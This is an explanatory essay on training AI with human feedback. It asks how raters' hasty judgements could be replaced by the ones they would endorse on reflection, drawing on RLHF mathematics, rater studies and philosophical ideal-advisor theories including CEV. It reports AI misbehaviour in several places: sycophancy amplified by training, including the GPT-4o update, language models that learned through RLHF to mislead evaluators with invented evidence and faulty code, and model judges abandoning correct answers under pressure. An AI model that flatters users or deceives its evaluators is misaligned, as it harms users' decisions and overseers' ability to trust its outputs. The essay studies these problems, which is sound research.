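# Idealising human feedback: training AI on the judgements people would endorse on reflection

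## What does it mean to idealise human feedback?

Idealising human feedback is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. Developers train assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on human feedback: ratings, comparisons, corrections and comments on the systems' outputs. The people who give it, called raters, may be paid annotators or ordinary users. They often judge hastily, without the relevant facts or under the influence of flattery, and training passes these flaws on to the system. The proposal is to train instead on the judgements raters would give after changes that they themselves regard as improvements.

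### How a choice becomes a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) sets out the three basic steps of RLHF. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect raters' preferences between replies and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies. Finally, they score the language model's replies with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Where a computer can check an answer, developers also reward correctness directly. Human preferences matter most where no such check exists, for instance in how bluntly an assistant should deliver bad news.

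In the usual set-up, a rater sees two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. Some developers offer a graded scale, from a slight preference to a strong one, but even then they commonly reduce the answer to a binary signal before fitting the reward model. The method relies on people finding it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But the resulting data contain little information. As Lambert points out, a "chosen" reply is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. The data also leave out the rater's reasons.

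Suppose a user shows an assistant her plan for a small business that would lose money on every sale. One reply praises her ambition and suggests finishing touches. Another politely explains why the business would fail. She prefers the flattering reply, yet when someone asks what she wants from an assistant, she says she wants to hear hard truths.

To turn choices like hers into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths noisily. Write f for the score of the flattering reply and c for the score of the candid one. The probability that a rater picks flattery is then

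P = exp(f) / (exp(f) + exp(c)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f − c))).

Only the gap f − c matters, since adding the same number to both scores leaves P where it was. To fit the scores, developers penalise the reward model for each comparison by −ln of the probability it gave to the reply the rater actually chose. If 70% of raters choose flattery, the average penalty is −0.7 ln P − 0.3 ln(1 − P), which is smallest when P = 0.7. Solving for the gap gives f − c = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in favour of flattery. If only 30% would choose flattery on reflection, the gap becomes ln(0.3/0.7), about −0.85, and the reward model now favours candour by exactly as much. (To keep to one person, one can read both percentages as the founder's own rate over many comparisons of this kind.)

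A gap of 0.85 sounds harmless, but the last step of training can widen its effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work with the ideal solution to the training problem, in which the trained system gives each reply a probability proportional to

(its probability before training) × exp(β × reward),

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high reward. Say the untrained system flatters the founder half the time. With β = 1 the trained system flatters her 70% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 3 the odds are (7/3)³, and it flatters her about 93% of the time. Reverse the sign of the gap and the same push brings flattery down to about 7%. So a good deal hangs on which of her judgements, the hasty or the reflective, developers feed in. Shapira and colleagues locate the source of the trouble in the learned reward: optimisation can amplify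 a bias there but does not create it.

The percentages are invented, and the real bias towards flattery is less regular. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. In their own two studies, with about 400 participants in all, people rated an assistant told to put accuracy before agreement as less respectful and less satisfying than the alternatives. This looks much like the founder's case,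 but the survey and the studies involved different people, so the results do not show that any one person both asks for candour and rates it lower.

However, Naveed and Fain found no gain in ratings when they made the assistant more sycophantic than its default, and participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) if anything disliked the extra flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analysed three preference datasets and found that preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, with many ties, and that the widest margins often came where agreement was appropriate. A 70% vote for flattering a bad plan is therefore possible, but we shouldn't assume it is typical.

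### The founder's two judgements

The founder's choice of the flattering reply is her *stated judgement*, the one she gave. Her *idealised judgement* is the one she would give after changes she herself regards as improvements, perhaps a night's sleep and a look at the accounts of similar firms. An *idealising procedure* is any rule for getting from the stated judgement to the idealised one. One that takes very little effort is to ask her again the next day. Another is to predict from her past answers what she would say after an hour with an accountant. These two procedures may well produce different answers.

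*Endorsement* is her approval, after consideration, of a judgement, a preference or a change in either. She can endorse the new choice, the step that led her to it, or both. For example, she might be glad of the hour with the accountant and still prefer the kinder reply.

The founder's wish to hear hard truths is a *meta-preference*, a preference about her own preferences or how they should be formed, weighed, changed or interpreted. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes people as acting on several layers of preference. They have short-term wants for comfort alongside longer-term commitments, which philosophers have analysed as preferences about which motives should govern action. On this view, the founder can pick flattery and ask for candour without being confused, because she has both preferences and the second is partly about the first. The paper uses "meta-preference"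 more narrowly, for limits on how a system may change a person while it pursues her well-being.

A meta-preference is evidence of what she would endorse, but it is not conclusive. People like to think they can take criticism, and she may have said "I want hard truths" as hastily as she made the click it is supposed to correct. Her statement is also vague, since she might mean that she wants the bad news bluntly, or only that she wants it somewhere in the reply.

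### Noise, facts and values

Three different operations could turn the founder's 70% into 30%, and the reward model would end up with the same gap of −0.85 in each case. The case for trusting the new figure depends heavily on which operation produced it.

One way to idealise the founder's feedback is to remove noise, since she may have clicked without reading or picked whichever reply was on the left. If these slips are purely random, they pull every preference towards an even split, so removing them makes her preference for flattery look stronger and cannot reverse it. Suppose a fifth of her choices are coin flips, and let p be her rate of choosing flattery when she pays attention. Then 0.7 = 0.8p + 0.1, so p = 0.75, and the gap in favour of flattery grows to ln 3, or about 1.1.

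Inconsistency in real ratings can be more than random slips. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) place ratings on a spectrum. At one end are answers from people who have no view and answer only because the task requires it. In the middle are preferences people form on the spot from whatever seems salient, and at the other end are stable preferences that survive rewording and repetition. They found that the inconsistency in two datasets was directionally biased. When they filtered out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The new majority is not necessarily closer to what people think, but the result does rule out treating the inconsistency as harmless random error. The founder, too, may have had no view about the two replies until someone asked her to choose, in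 which case there is no underlying preference for a procedure to recover.

A second operation supplies missing facts. Suppose the founder wants her business to survive but does not know that three similar firms in her town have closed within a year. When she learns about the closures, she picks the candid reply. This is the easiest kind of change to defend, because only her information has changed and her aims are the same. Someone still has to select the facts and decide how to present them, and a true but frightening story about one bankruptcy may influence her more than the failure rate for the whole trade.

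The remaining operation changes what she values. After a year with a demanding mentor, she cares less about encouragement and comes to enjoy criticism. Her earlier choice was not a mistake, at least by the standards she had then. Here idealising starts to look like replacing one person's preferences with another's, although the boundary is hard to draw. A procedure that lets her existing wish for candour override her existing wish for comfort may be changing her values, or it may only be interpreting them correctly. Kanwal and Tran note that once preferences come in layers, it is unclear which layer should have authority. We cannot settle this from the comparison data, which do not record layers.

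### An early definition, and who decides

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, gave the idea an influential form in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They list reasons why people's direct answers about what is better or worse go wrong, including cognitive and ethical biases, lack of relevant knowledge, and limits on how much a person can work out in the time available. They then imagine a person whose biases have been pointed out in a way that helps them avoid those biases, who has all the knowledge in the world, and who can think for as long as they like. Alignment could then be defined as "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed". Irving and Askell equate this with what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and particular judgements fit together and further reflection changes neither. They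 speak mainly of a single individual because they consider the problem hard enough for one.

A founder who can think without limit may come to value different things in the process, and the definition's wording allows this even though it appears to cover only the repair of defects.

Irving and Askell doubted their own definition, because they thought it unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual human beings. They cited the economist Robert Sugden, who rejects the idea that a person is a perfectly rational chooser inside "an error-prone psychological shell". If Sugden is right, the founder has no settled views about business advice underneath her biases. Removing the biases would partly create the answer it is supposed to uncover, and removing them in a different order might create a different answer. Irving and Askell took this as a reason to run experiments with real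 people, and concentrated on debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. They also expected some uncertainty to remain however much people reflect. A system should then recognise its uncertainty and, where possible, choose an action that is reasonable either way, or wait. In the founder's case, that might mean stating the losses plainly and letting her decide what to do about them.

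The harder problem is that someone must decide which changes are improvements. A night's sleep, an hour with an accountant and a weekend with a motivational speaker could each change the founder's choice. Most people would count the first two as improvements and hesitate over the third, but the Bradley–Terry formula applies in the same way to the choices that result from all three.

At present developers largely make that decision. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, whose training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became markedly more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), users who tried the update before release seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.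 The company concluded that it was responsible for interpreting feedback correctly. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, which is a kind of idealising procedure that the company itself chose. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic wrote and uses in training its Claude models, likewise distinguishes helpfulness from "pleasing the user" and ties it to care for people's deep interests and intentions. It also asks Claude to treat people as adults who can determine what is good for them.

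Under the proposal to idealise feedback, the person giving the feedback decides what counts as an improvement. If the founder would not regard the speaker's weekend as an improvement, then what she would say after it is not her idealised judgement, even if a developer might think it wise. This protects her from being told that somebody else's taste is what she would endorse on reflection.

It also leads to a regress. Her judgement about which changes are improvements is made in the same hurry and is as open to flattery as her other judgements. Idealising it requires a further judgement about how to do so. A commenter on *A theory of human values*, a post by the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, argues that at some point one has to hand control to a reflection procedure specified in advance. Whoever specifies that procedure keeps some of the power that the proposal was meant to give away.

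The answer can also depend on when she is asked. Kanwal and Tran define "reflective endorsement" by the preferences a person has at the end of the process. After a year of expert flattery, the founder might sincerely say she is glad nobody discouraged her, even though she might well have refused that year if someone had described it to her at the start. If her final preferences were the only test, the flattery would pass, which is one reason Kanwal and Tran add separate limits on manipulation.

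## Which faults in their ratings would people want corrected?

The founder would probably take back some of her ratings and stand by others. To find out which, someone could show her each rating again, point out what looks wrong with it and let her decide. Researchers who look for faults in human feedback have more often compared the ratings with a standard of their own, such as a correct answer or a safety policy. This can show that the ratings fall short of the standard, but the raters may not accept that standard.

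### Approving answers that are wrong

Raters have the least reason to defend a rating when they were trying to pick the correct answer and the system misled them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models with RLHF and asked people to check the results. They hired 35 evaluators through Upwork, a freelancing site, to judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs, with ten minutes for each and the chance to run their own tests. On the reading task, a correct verdict earned $3 and an incorrect one $1.50.

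RLHF made the models more convincing but barely more accurate. In one version of the reading task, the reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena (also known as LMArena), a public website where users compare replies from two models. RLHF with this reward model raised evaluators' approval by 9.4 percentage points. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% after. The increase was about as large with a reward model built for the task, and it was 18.3 points for programs. The trained models cherry-picked or invented evidence for wrong answers, and they wrote faulty programs that passed the few simple tests people tried.

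Wen and colleagues did not ask the evaluators whether they regretted these approvals. But the evaluators had taken a job finding the right answers, and few of them would defend an approval after seeing the passage that refutes it. On the reading task, three to five people with no time limit settled each reference answer, so the correction amounts to more time and a few more opinions, which most people would count as improvements. The models were weak by current standards, so the size of the effect may well differ for today's assistants.

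### Defending a choice one did not make

Many comparisons have no correct answer to check against, and *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that raters' explanations show whether they stand by their choices. Fifty people recruited online each made 20 comparisons between AI replies. After four of these comparisons, they were shown the reply they had rejected, told they had selected it and asked why. People objected in 18 of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen a reply that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected reply, which claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

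Although 91% of swaps passed without objection, this figure is easy to overinterpret. People clearly defended the substitute in only 42 of these cases, about a fifth. In 69, the justification drew on the reply the person had really chosen, so some memory of the choice survived. In the other 71, it was too vague to trace to either reply. The page also showed only one reply, whereas professional rating interfaces often keep both in view.

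Wu told the participants about the swaps afterwards but did not ask which reply they would keep. Some of them may have had no preference, like the people at one end of Ghafouri and colleagues' spectrum. Others may have read carelessly and would welcome a second look. In either case, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to idealise feedback by using approval after the fact as a test of endorsement, because the participants approved, apparently in good faith, of choices that the experimenter had made for them.

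Unreliable labels can also do damage that developers don't notice. Wu randomly swapped labels in a standard dataset and trained reward models on the result. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected replies for a small model, and it took about 33% to do the same for a larger one. Developers usually check how often the reward model ranks the chosen reply higher, which can change little when the gap shrinks because the same reply mostly still scores higher. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels, this rate fell by only 0.9 percentage points for the small model.

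Developers can't simply hand the job to language models either. Wu tested fifteen of them as judges, and nine almost always detected the error when the experimenter calmly attributed the wrong choice to them. But when the experimenter stated their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice about 91% of the time.

### Preferring longer answers

The founder says she wants one thing and rewards another. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked for such mismatches in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. In it, 1,396 people said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality, safety and creativity, and then rated 29,347 replies from 21 models. Among replies to the same prompt, length had the strongest association with ratings. One standard deviation of extra length went with 5.56 more points on a 100-point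 scale, although the survey didn't ask about length. Phrases that signal caution made almost no difference (0.05 points), even though people rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100 on average.

The mismatch between what people say they value and what their ratings reward depends heavily on how the qualities are measured, so it may not mean that people don't know what they want. When Chen and colleagues used features of the text, such as caution phrases for safety, people who cared more about a quality rewarded it by only 0.08 points more, which is indistinguishable from zero. When they used other participants' impressions of each model, the figure was 0.93. Both figures are for an increase of one standard deviation in both the quality and its importance to the rater. Averaging over many people's impressions may account for part of the difference. Still, some of the apparent fault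 lay in the text-based measure, and a developer who corrected the ratings to favour caution phrases would have pushed them towards something the raters hadn't asked for.

Researchers commonly call raters' preference for longer answers a bias. The raters' written comments give some idea of whether they would agree. Chen and colleagues detected a request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and a request for longer answers from 24%. Their detection rules miss most indirect requests, so the true shares are probably higher. People who had asked for brevity in other conversations also rewarded length less in their ratings. On the paper's estimates, someone who asked for it in all their other conversations would give length roughly no weight.

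So a blanket penalty on length would override something that many of these people wanted. But longer replies also seemed to them more factual and informative. A rater who took length as a sign of accuracy would presumably want to know if the longer reply was less accurate. Chen and colleagues had no independent check of accuracy.

### Votes against refusals

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven feedback datasets for patterns without deciding in advance what to look for. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the difference between two replies into a handful of features, and had a language model describe each feature in words. They estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of winning. On LMArena, refusing the user's request had the largest effect, lowering a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points.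 Many of the refused requests were toxic, and users often voted for the reply that complied.

Movva and colleagues call such votes misaligned. They reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the comparisons that showed the pattern most strongly and trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on the safety part of a benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its other scores did not measurably fall. This worked as a safety measure, but nothing suggests that the voters saw their votes as mistakes. Someone who asks for a sexual role-play and votes for the reply that provides it has probably expressed her preference accurately.

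A correction of this sort is *designer-chosen*, meaning that the developer decides what the rating should have been, whether or not the rater agrees. A correction is *rater-endorsed* if the rater would accept it once she saw the fault and the proposed change. Some corrections are both, and a likely example is fixing the approvals that Wen and colleagues' evaluators gave to wrong answers. Developers can have good reason to make corrections that raters would reject, since a harmful reply may injure people other than the raters. Protecting those people then justifies the correction, and the developer shouldn't describe the result as what the raters would want on reflection.

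In one case the ratings may need no correction. In Community Alignment, another of the seven datasets, replies that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves at the centre or on the left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. The annotators could stand by every vote and still object if a reward model learned from those votes to score environmental advice lower on every prompt.

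### Wrong beliefs about the system

A rating can also be reasonable but based on a false belief. The founder may prefer the encouraging reply because she assumes the assistant will warn her before she signs a lease. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ratings in general depend on what raters think the system can do. In its example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road well away from it. A rater who believes the car drives perfectly prefers the cliff road, but a car that learns from her and drives imperfectly may go over the edge.

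To make this precise, let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect if the system takes action a in situation s and then carries on in its own way. The value depends on how well the system will act afterwards, which the rater has to guess. Write Q_belief for the values that follow from her guess. Write Q_ideal for the values under an idealised set of beliefs, meaning beliefs that would lead her to give the labels that train the best system obtainable from the same comparisons. The mismatch for one action is

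δ = |Q_ideal(s, a) − Q_belief(s, a)|.

If the rater's beliefs are off by δ for a single action, then

J_trained ≥ J_best − δ / (1 − γ).

J is the total reward a system can expect, with each step's reward counting γ times as much as the one before (γ lies between 0 and 1). The system trained on the mistaken rater's choices falls short of the best one by at most δ/(1 − γ), because an error of size δ can only make her prefer an action that is at most δ worse than the right one. In the worst case, the system takes such an action at every step and loses δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). With δ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 20.

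The proof makes the strong assumptions that the rater compares single steps and never slips, and that the system follows every preference without generalising from one situation to another. When a rater has several mistaken beliefs, Dandekar and colleagues put the largest δ into the formula. This looks too optimistic if the rater both underrates the best action and overrates the alternative, because the two errors add up.

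The idealised beliefs also need not be true, because they are defined by how well the resulting ratings train the assistant. Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a grid with cliffs while making random moves at a fixed rate. When the rate was 10%, simulated raters who assumed the agent made no random moves trained a better agent than those who knew the true rate (average returns of 3.11 and 1.47). At the other three rates tested, raters with accurate beliefs trained the best agent. The founder would surely accept accurate information about what the assistant can do, but she is much less likely to accept a falsehood on the grounds that her ratings would then train a better assistant.

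To test whether beliefs affect ratings, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car. Each of the 15 pairs showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing. Seeing the crash may also have made danger more vivid without changing anyone's view of the car's abilities, so the study supports the theory only modestly.

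Dandekar and colleagues suggest that developers tell raters about a system's known limits, or show them its current behaviour as they work. Either would leave the judgement with the rater. Other researchers infer what the rater believed and reinterpret her rating, or collect feedback after she has seen the consequences.

### Training raters to suit the algorithm

Any algorithm that learns from people's comparisons has to assume something about how they make them. When the assumption is wrong, one can change it or try to change how people compare. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, tries to make people's comparisons fit the assumption. It uses a game where a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Some algorithms assume that people prefer the clip with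 more points, while others assume that they prefer the clip whose moves come closer to the best possible play. These assumptions can favour different clips, for instance when a vehicle collects a coin by driving away from its destination.

Showing the relevant number beside each clip shifted people's choices towards whichever rule the researchers had picked, with 39 to 43 people in each group. So did teaching people to work out the number, with ten in each group. Changing only the question had weaker effects, with nine in each group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards counting points, while asking about "better decision-making" had no significant effect. The algorithm usually learned more accurate rewards from the influenced choices, but it did comparatively poorly with people who had learned to count points.

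Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they try to change only how people express their values, not the values themselves. A rater who wants the system to understand her might agree to this. But in the game everyone had learned the same table of points, so there was a fixed set of values to express. The founder has no such table. She may choose flattery if a developer asks which reply has the better immediate outcome, and candour if he asks which shows better judgement, so his choice of question partly determines her answer. The experiments measured how closely people followed the chosen rule, not whether they agreed with it, which makes this a designer-chosen correction even if many raters would have consented.

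### When the choice and the principle conflict

Decision researchers have asked people this directly, using gambles. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble that offers a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each. Together, these choices therefore violate the independence principle, which holds that whatever two options have in common should not affect the choice between them.

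In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people problems of this kind with written arguments for and against the principle, then let them choose again. Violations persisted even after people had read the case for it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck first asked people which principles they wanted their decisions to satisfy. They then had them choose between gambles, pointed out any conflict with those principles, and let them reconsider. Many people wanted to follow the standard principles and revised their choices to fit.

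The difference may come partly from the procedure, since someone who has just endorsed a principle has a reason to follow it that Slovic and Tversky's participants lacked. Either way, we can't tell from a conflict alone whether the principle or the choice is mistaken. Always changing the choice to fit the principle would have overruled people who had read the argument and rejected it, but always keeping the choice would have preserved what others regarded as errors.

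Gambles are much simpler than ratings of advice, but the founder is in a similar position. If she saw her vote for flattery next to her wish for hard truths, she might change the vote, or decide that she wants hard truths only about money and not about her writing. She might also keep both, because she wants candour in general but kindness tonight. An idealising procedure that made her consistent anyway would be applying the designer's principle.

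## Can the ideal judgement be defined by better conditions for judging?

One could define the founder's idealised judgement as whatever she would judge under good conditions, and describe those conditions instead of correcting her ratings fault by fault. Philosophers have worked on such definitions since the nineteenth century, mainly to say what is good for a person. Henry Sidgwick suggested in *The Methods of Ethics* that something is desirable if a person would desire it given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. The emotional part of the forecast requires more than knowing the facts, since the founder may know that most shops like hers fail and still be unable to imagine telling her parents that their money has gone.

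Later writers added clear reasoning and calm to these conditions. Their definitions, commonly known as full-information or ideal-advisor theories, are similar but differ on whose situation the better-informed self should consider. They therefore lead to different conclusions in the founder's case.

### What the informed self wants, and for whom

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), defined a rational desire as one that would survive cognitive psychotherapy, his term for a process in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at the moments when they bear on her choices. Brandt allowed only facts available from the science or public evidence of the day. He also excluded evaluative language and the influence of other people's prestige, so that only the facts would change her desires. He expected the process to weaken certain desires, including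 exaggerated wants left over from early deprivation. If the founder craves praise because she had little of it as a child, the craving may fade once she keeps reminding herself how much she gets now.

By the end, though, she also knows that her plan loses money on every sale. She would learn nothing new from the candid reply, so if someone asks which reply she would like to receive, she might as well choose the pleasant one. A test based only on what the informed founder wants for herself can therefore favour flattery, even though the actual founder still needs to hear about the losses. Brandt was defining rational desires in general, and his test works better on her desire to open the shop, which she would probably lose once she knew the plan was unprofitable.

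Peter Railton avoided this problem by having the informed self advise the actual one. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie, whom Railton calls Lonnie-Plus, would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. In *Facts and Values* (also 1986), Railton defines a person's good as what they would want themselves to want if they considered their actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning.

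For the founder, this favours the candid reply, because her informed self knows that she is unaware of the losses. The advisor also takes her weaknesses into account. If she tends to stop reading at the first discouraging sentence, the advisor would want the reply to open kindly and mention the losses in the second paragraph. If she is exhausted and can do nothing before Monday, the advisor may want the bad news to wait.

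Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that a person's informed self can't want her to want something unless she could rationally acquire that desire. The informed self's wishes for her are therefore limited by the information it could reliably convey to her. On this view, the informed founder can want her actual self to prefer candour, since a page of sums is enough to show why. She couldn't want her actual self to give up business for pottery because of an insight that takes thirty years of making pots to understand. This restriction suits anyone who wants raters to endorse the corrections to their ratings, but Shemmer grants that it conflicts with common intuitions about what is good for people.

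Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), defines a person's reasons for action by what their fully rational self would advise. This advisor has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and she deliberates well. Deliberating well includes imagining the options properly and making her desires more coherent, free of compulsion and emotional disturbance. But what someone would do under ideal conditions can be a bad thing to do under real ones. In *Internal Reasons* (1995), Smith discusses a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. If he were calm, he would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But he is furious and would probably hit his opponent with his racket if he walked over, so his rational self would want him to leave the court.

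Smith and Railton would probably both give the founder the candid reply. They could disagree about her brother, who has the same plan but would want only encouragement even if he were fully informed. Railton can accept that candour is good for her and encouragement for him. Smith holds that people have reasons for action only if all fully rational people would converge on what to want in the same circumstances. He lets those circumstances include a person's tastes, so the brother's liking for encouragement might justify a different reply. If it doesn't, and the siblings' fully rational selves still disagree, then on Smith's account neither has a reason to prefer either reply.

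The difference between wanting and advising affects how a developer should word questions for raters. If he asks "Which reply would you prefer if you knew the plan would fail?", he collects the informed founder's own taste. The reward model needs her advice, which he can collect by asking "Knowing that the plan will fail, which reply would you want someone in your position to get?"

### Coherent extrapolated volition

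In AI alignment, the best-known definition of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Yudkowsky proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as a goal for an AI far more capable than any person, not as a method for cleaning up ratings. He warned that parts of the essay were already out of date when he published it. He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's *volition* is for box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

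The AI extrapolates a person's volition by adding knowledge she lacks to a model of her mind and working out what she would then want. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to allow for people thinking faster and better, becoming more like the people they wish they were, and growing up further together.

Yudkowsky's example of Fred, who decides to kill Steve, shows what the wish to be a better person adds. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody must stop him. But Fred also hates Steve, and he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. If he felt less hatred, he would be horrified at his earlier self, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The founder's wish to be someone who can take criticism could likewise exclude her craving for praise from her volition.

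This definition already includes meta-preferences, and another clause gives them a larger role. Yudkowsky wanted people's volitions "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Before the AI works out what Fred wants overall, it works out which of his desires he wants it to consider. The founder could tell it to ignore her craving for praise and keep her fondness for kindness. She could presumably also rule out any version of herself who had spent a weekend with the motivational speaker. Under CEV, her own wishes help determine the conditions for judging, whereas Railton fixes them in advance, so a founder who would hate to know everything still gets an all-knowing advisor.

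However, her control is incomplete. Yudkowsky let the AI rewrite or replace the whole procedure if people's volitions called for it, but the programmers must supply a first version that works well enough to determine whether they do. He acknowledged that different first versions might lead to different end points, each acceptable by its own standards.

Yudkowsky also described three things that can make an extrapolation less trustworthy. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. The candid reply is a short distance away, because the founder would agree once someone took her through the sums. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when she might go either way after a year with a demanding mentor. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when she would resent both getting the candid reply and not getting it. When spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should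 leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

Yudkowsky set a stricter limit for people who help other people. A friend shouldn't extrapolate beyond the point where the person would readily agree, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky's reasons were that human extrapolations are unreliable and that people are too fond of running other people's lives. He thought a very powerful AI needed different precautions, since an AI that granted Fred a disastrous wish because he insisted would not be helping him. But the concern about unreliable extrapolation clearly applies to today's assistants as well as to friends.

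"Coherent" means that the AI should act where many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree and few strongly object. Yudkowsky didn't want it to simply count people, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. A Bradley–Terry reward model would favour the majority's option in the same population. If the remaining 30% have no view and split evenly, that option wins 75% of the comparisons and gets a reward ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than the alternative, however little the majority cares. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Later in the essay he questioned building these rules into the first version, because a requirement to compromise could make that version too hard to replace.

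When there is only one founder and two replies, the coherence requirement makes no difference, and CEV will usually favour the candid reply, as Railton's definition does. The two definitions could favour different replies if she wished above all to be someone who takes risks and ignores the odds. Railton's advisor would weigh that wish, as one of many desires, against the losses. Under CEV, the wish helps determine who the ideal founder is, and a founder of that sort might want the encouraging reply.

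### Can one person know enough to compare?

Full information may be impossible to have when choosing between whole ways of life. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers people who must choose between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business. Each path would turn the chooser into a different person, with different loves and hates, and she has to compare the paths before she has become either person.

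Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, asks how an informed self could learn what each life is like from the inside. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, she can't learn what a first kiss is like for someone who has never kissed anyone once she remembers a kiss from an earlier life. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, her verdicts may depend on which life she judges from, and it is unclear how to combine them into one.

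Even if a single self could hold all this knowledge, she might no longer be fit to speak for the founder. Robert Noggle explains in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* that much of the appeal of basing a person's good on her desires comes from the idea that the standards for judging her life should not be completely alien to her own ends. Rosati worries, as Shemmer reports, that becoming fully informed would change a person so much that we couldn't rule out repugnant new traits. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related point that the limitations the theory removes do much to shape how we value things. A self with ten thousand brilliant careers behind her might find the founder's one small shop dull. Railton's advisor faces the same problem, because her advice is only worth having if she still cares about the person she advises.

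*Against utilitarianism*, a forum review of this debate by the writer Gwern, argues that Sobel demands too much by assuming that the ideal judge must never make a mistake. A judge who sometimes contradicts herself could still be far better placed than the founder is now. The review also describes Stephen Campbell's reply that a ranking of lives, like a person's ranking of ice creams, can be accurate without being perfectly precise. One commenter adds that if informed selves disagree about which of two lives to recommend, we can call the lives incomparable. Murphy rejects idealised desires altogether but allows that a theory requiring less information might escape the objection.

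A modest requirement is enough for most human feedback. To compare the two replies, the founder needs the sums and perhaps an evening with somebody whose shop failed, and neither would make her a very different person. The objection still applies when the assistant's answer helps to decide what sort of life she will lead, such as whether to go into business at all. And if full information is no longer required, someone must once again decide which facts are relevant.

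### Why improve on what people want?

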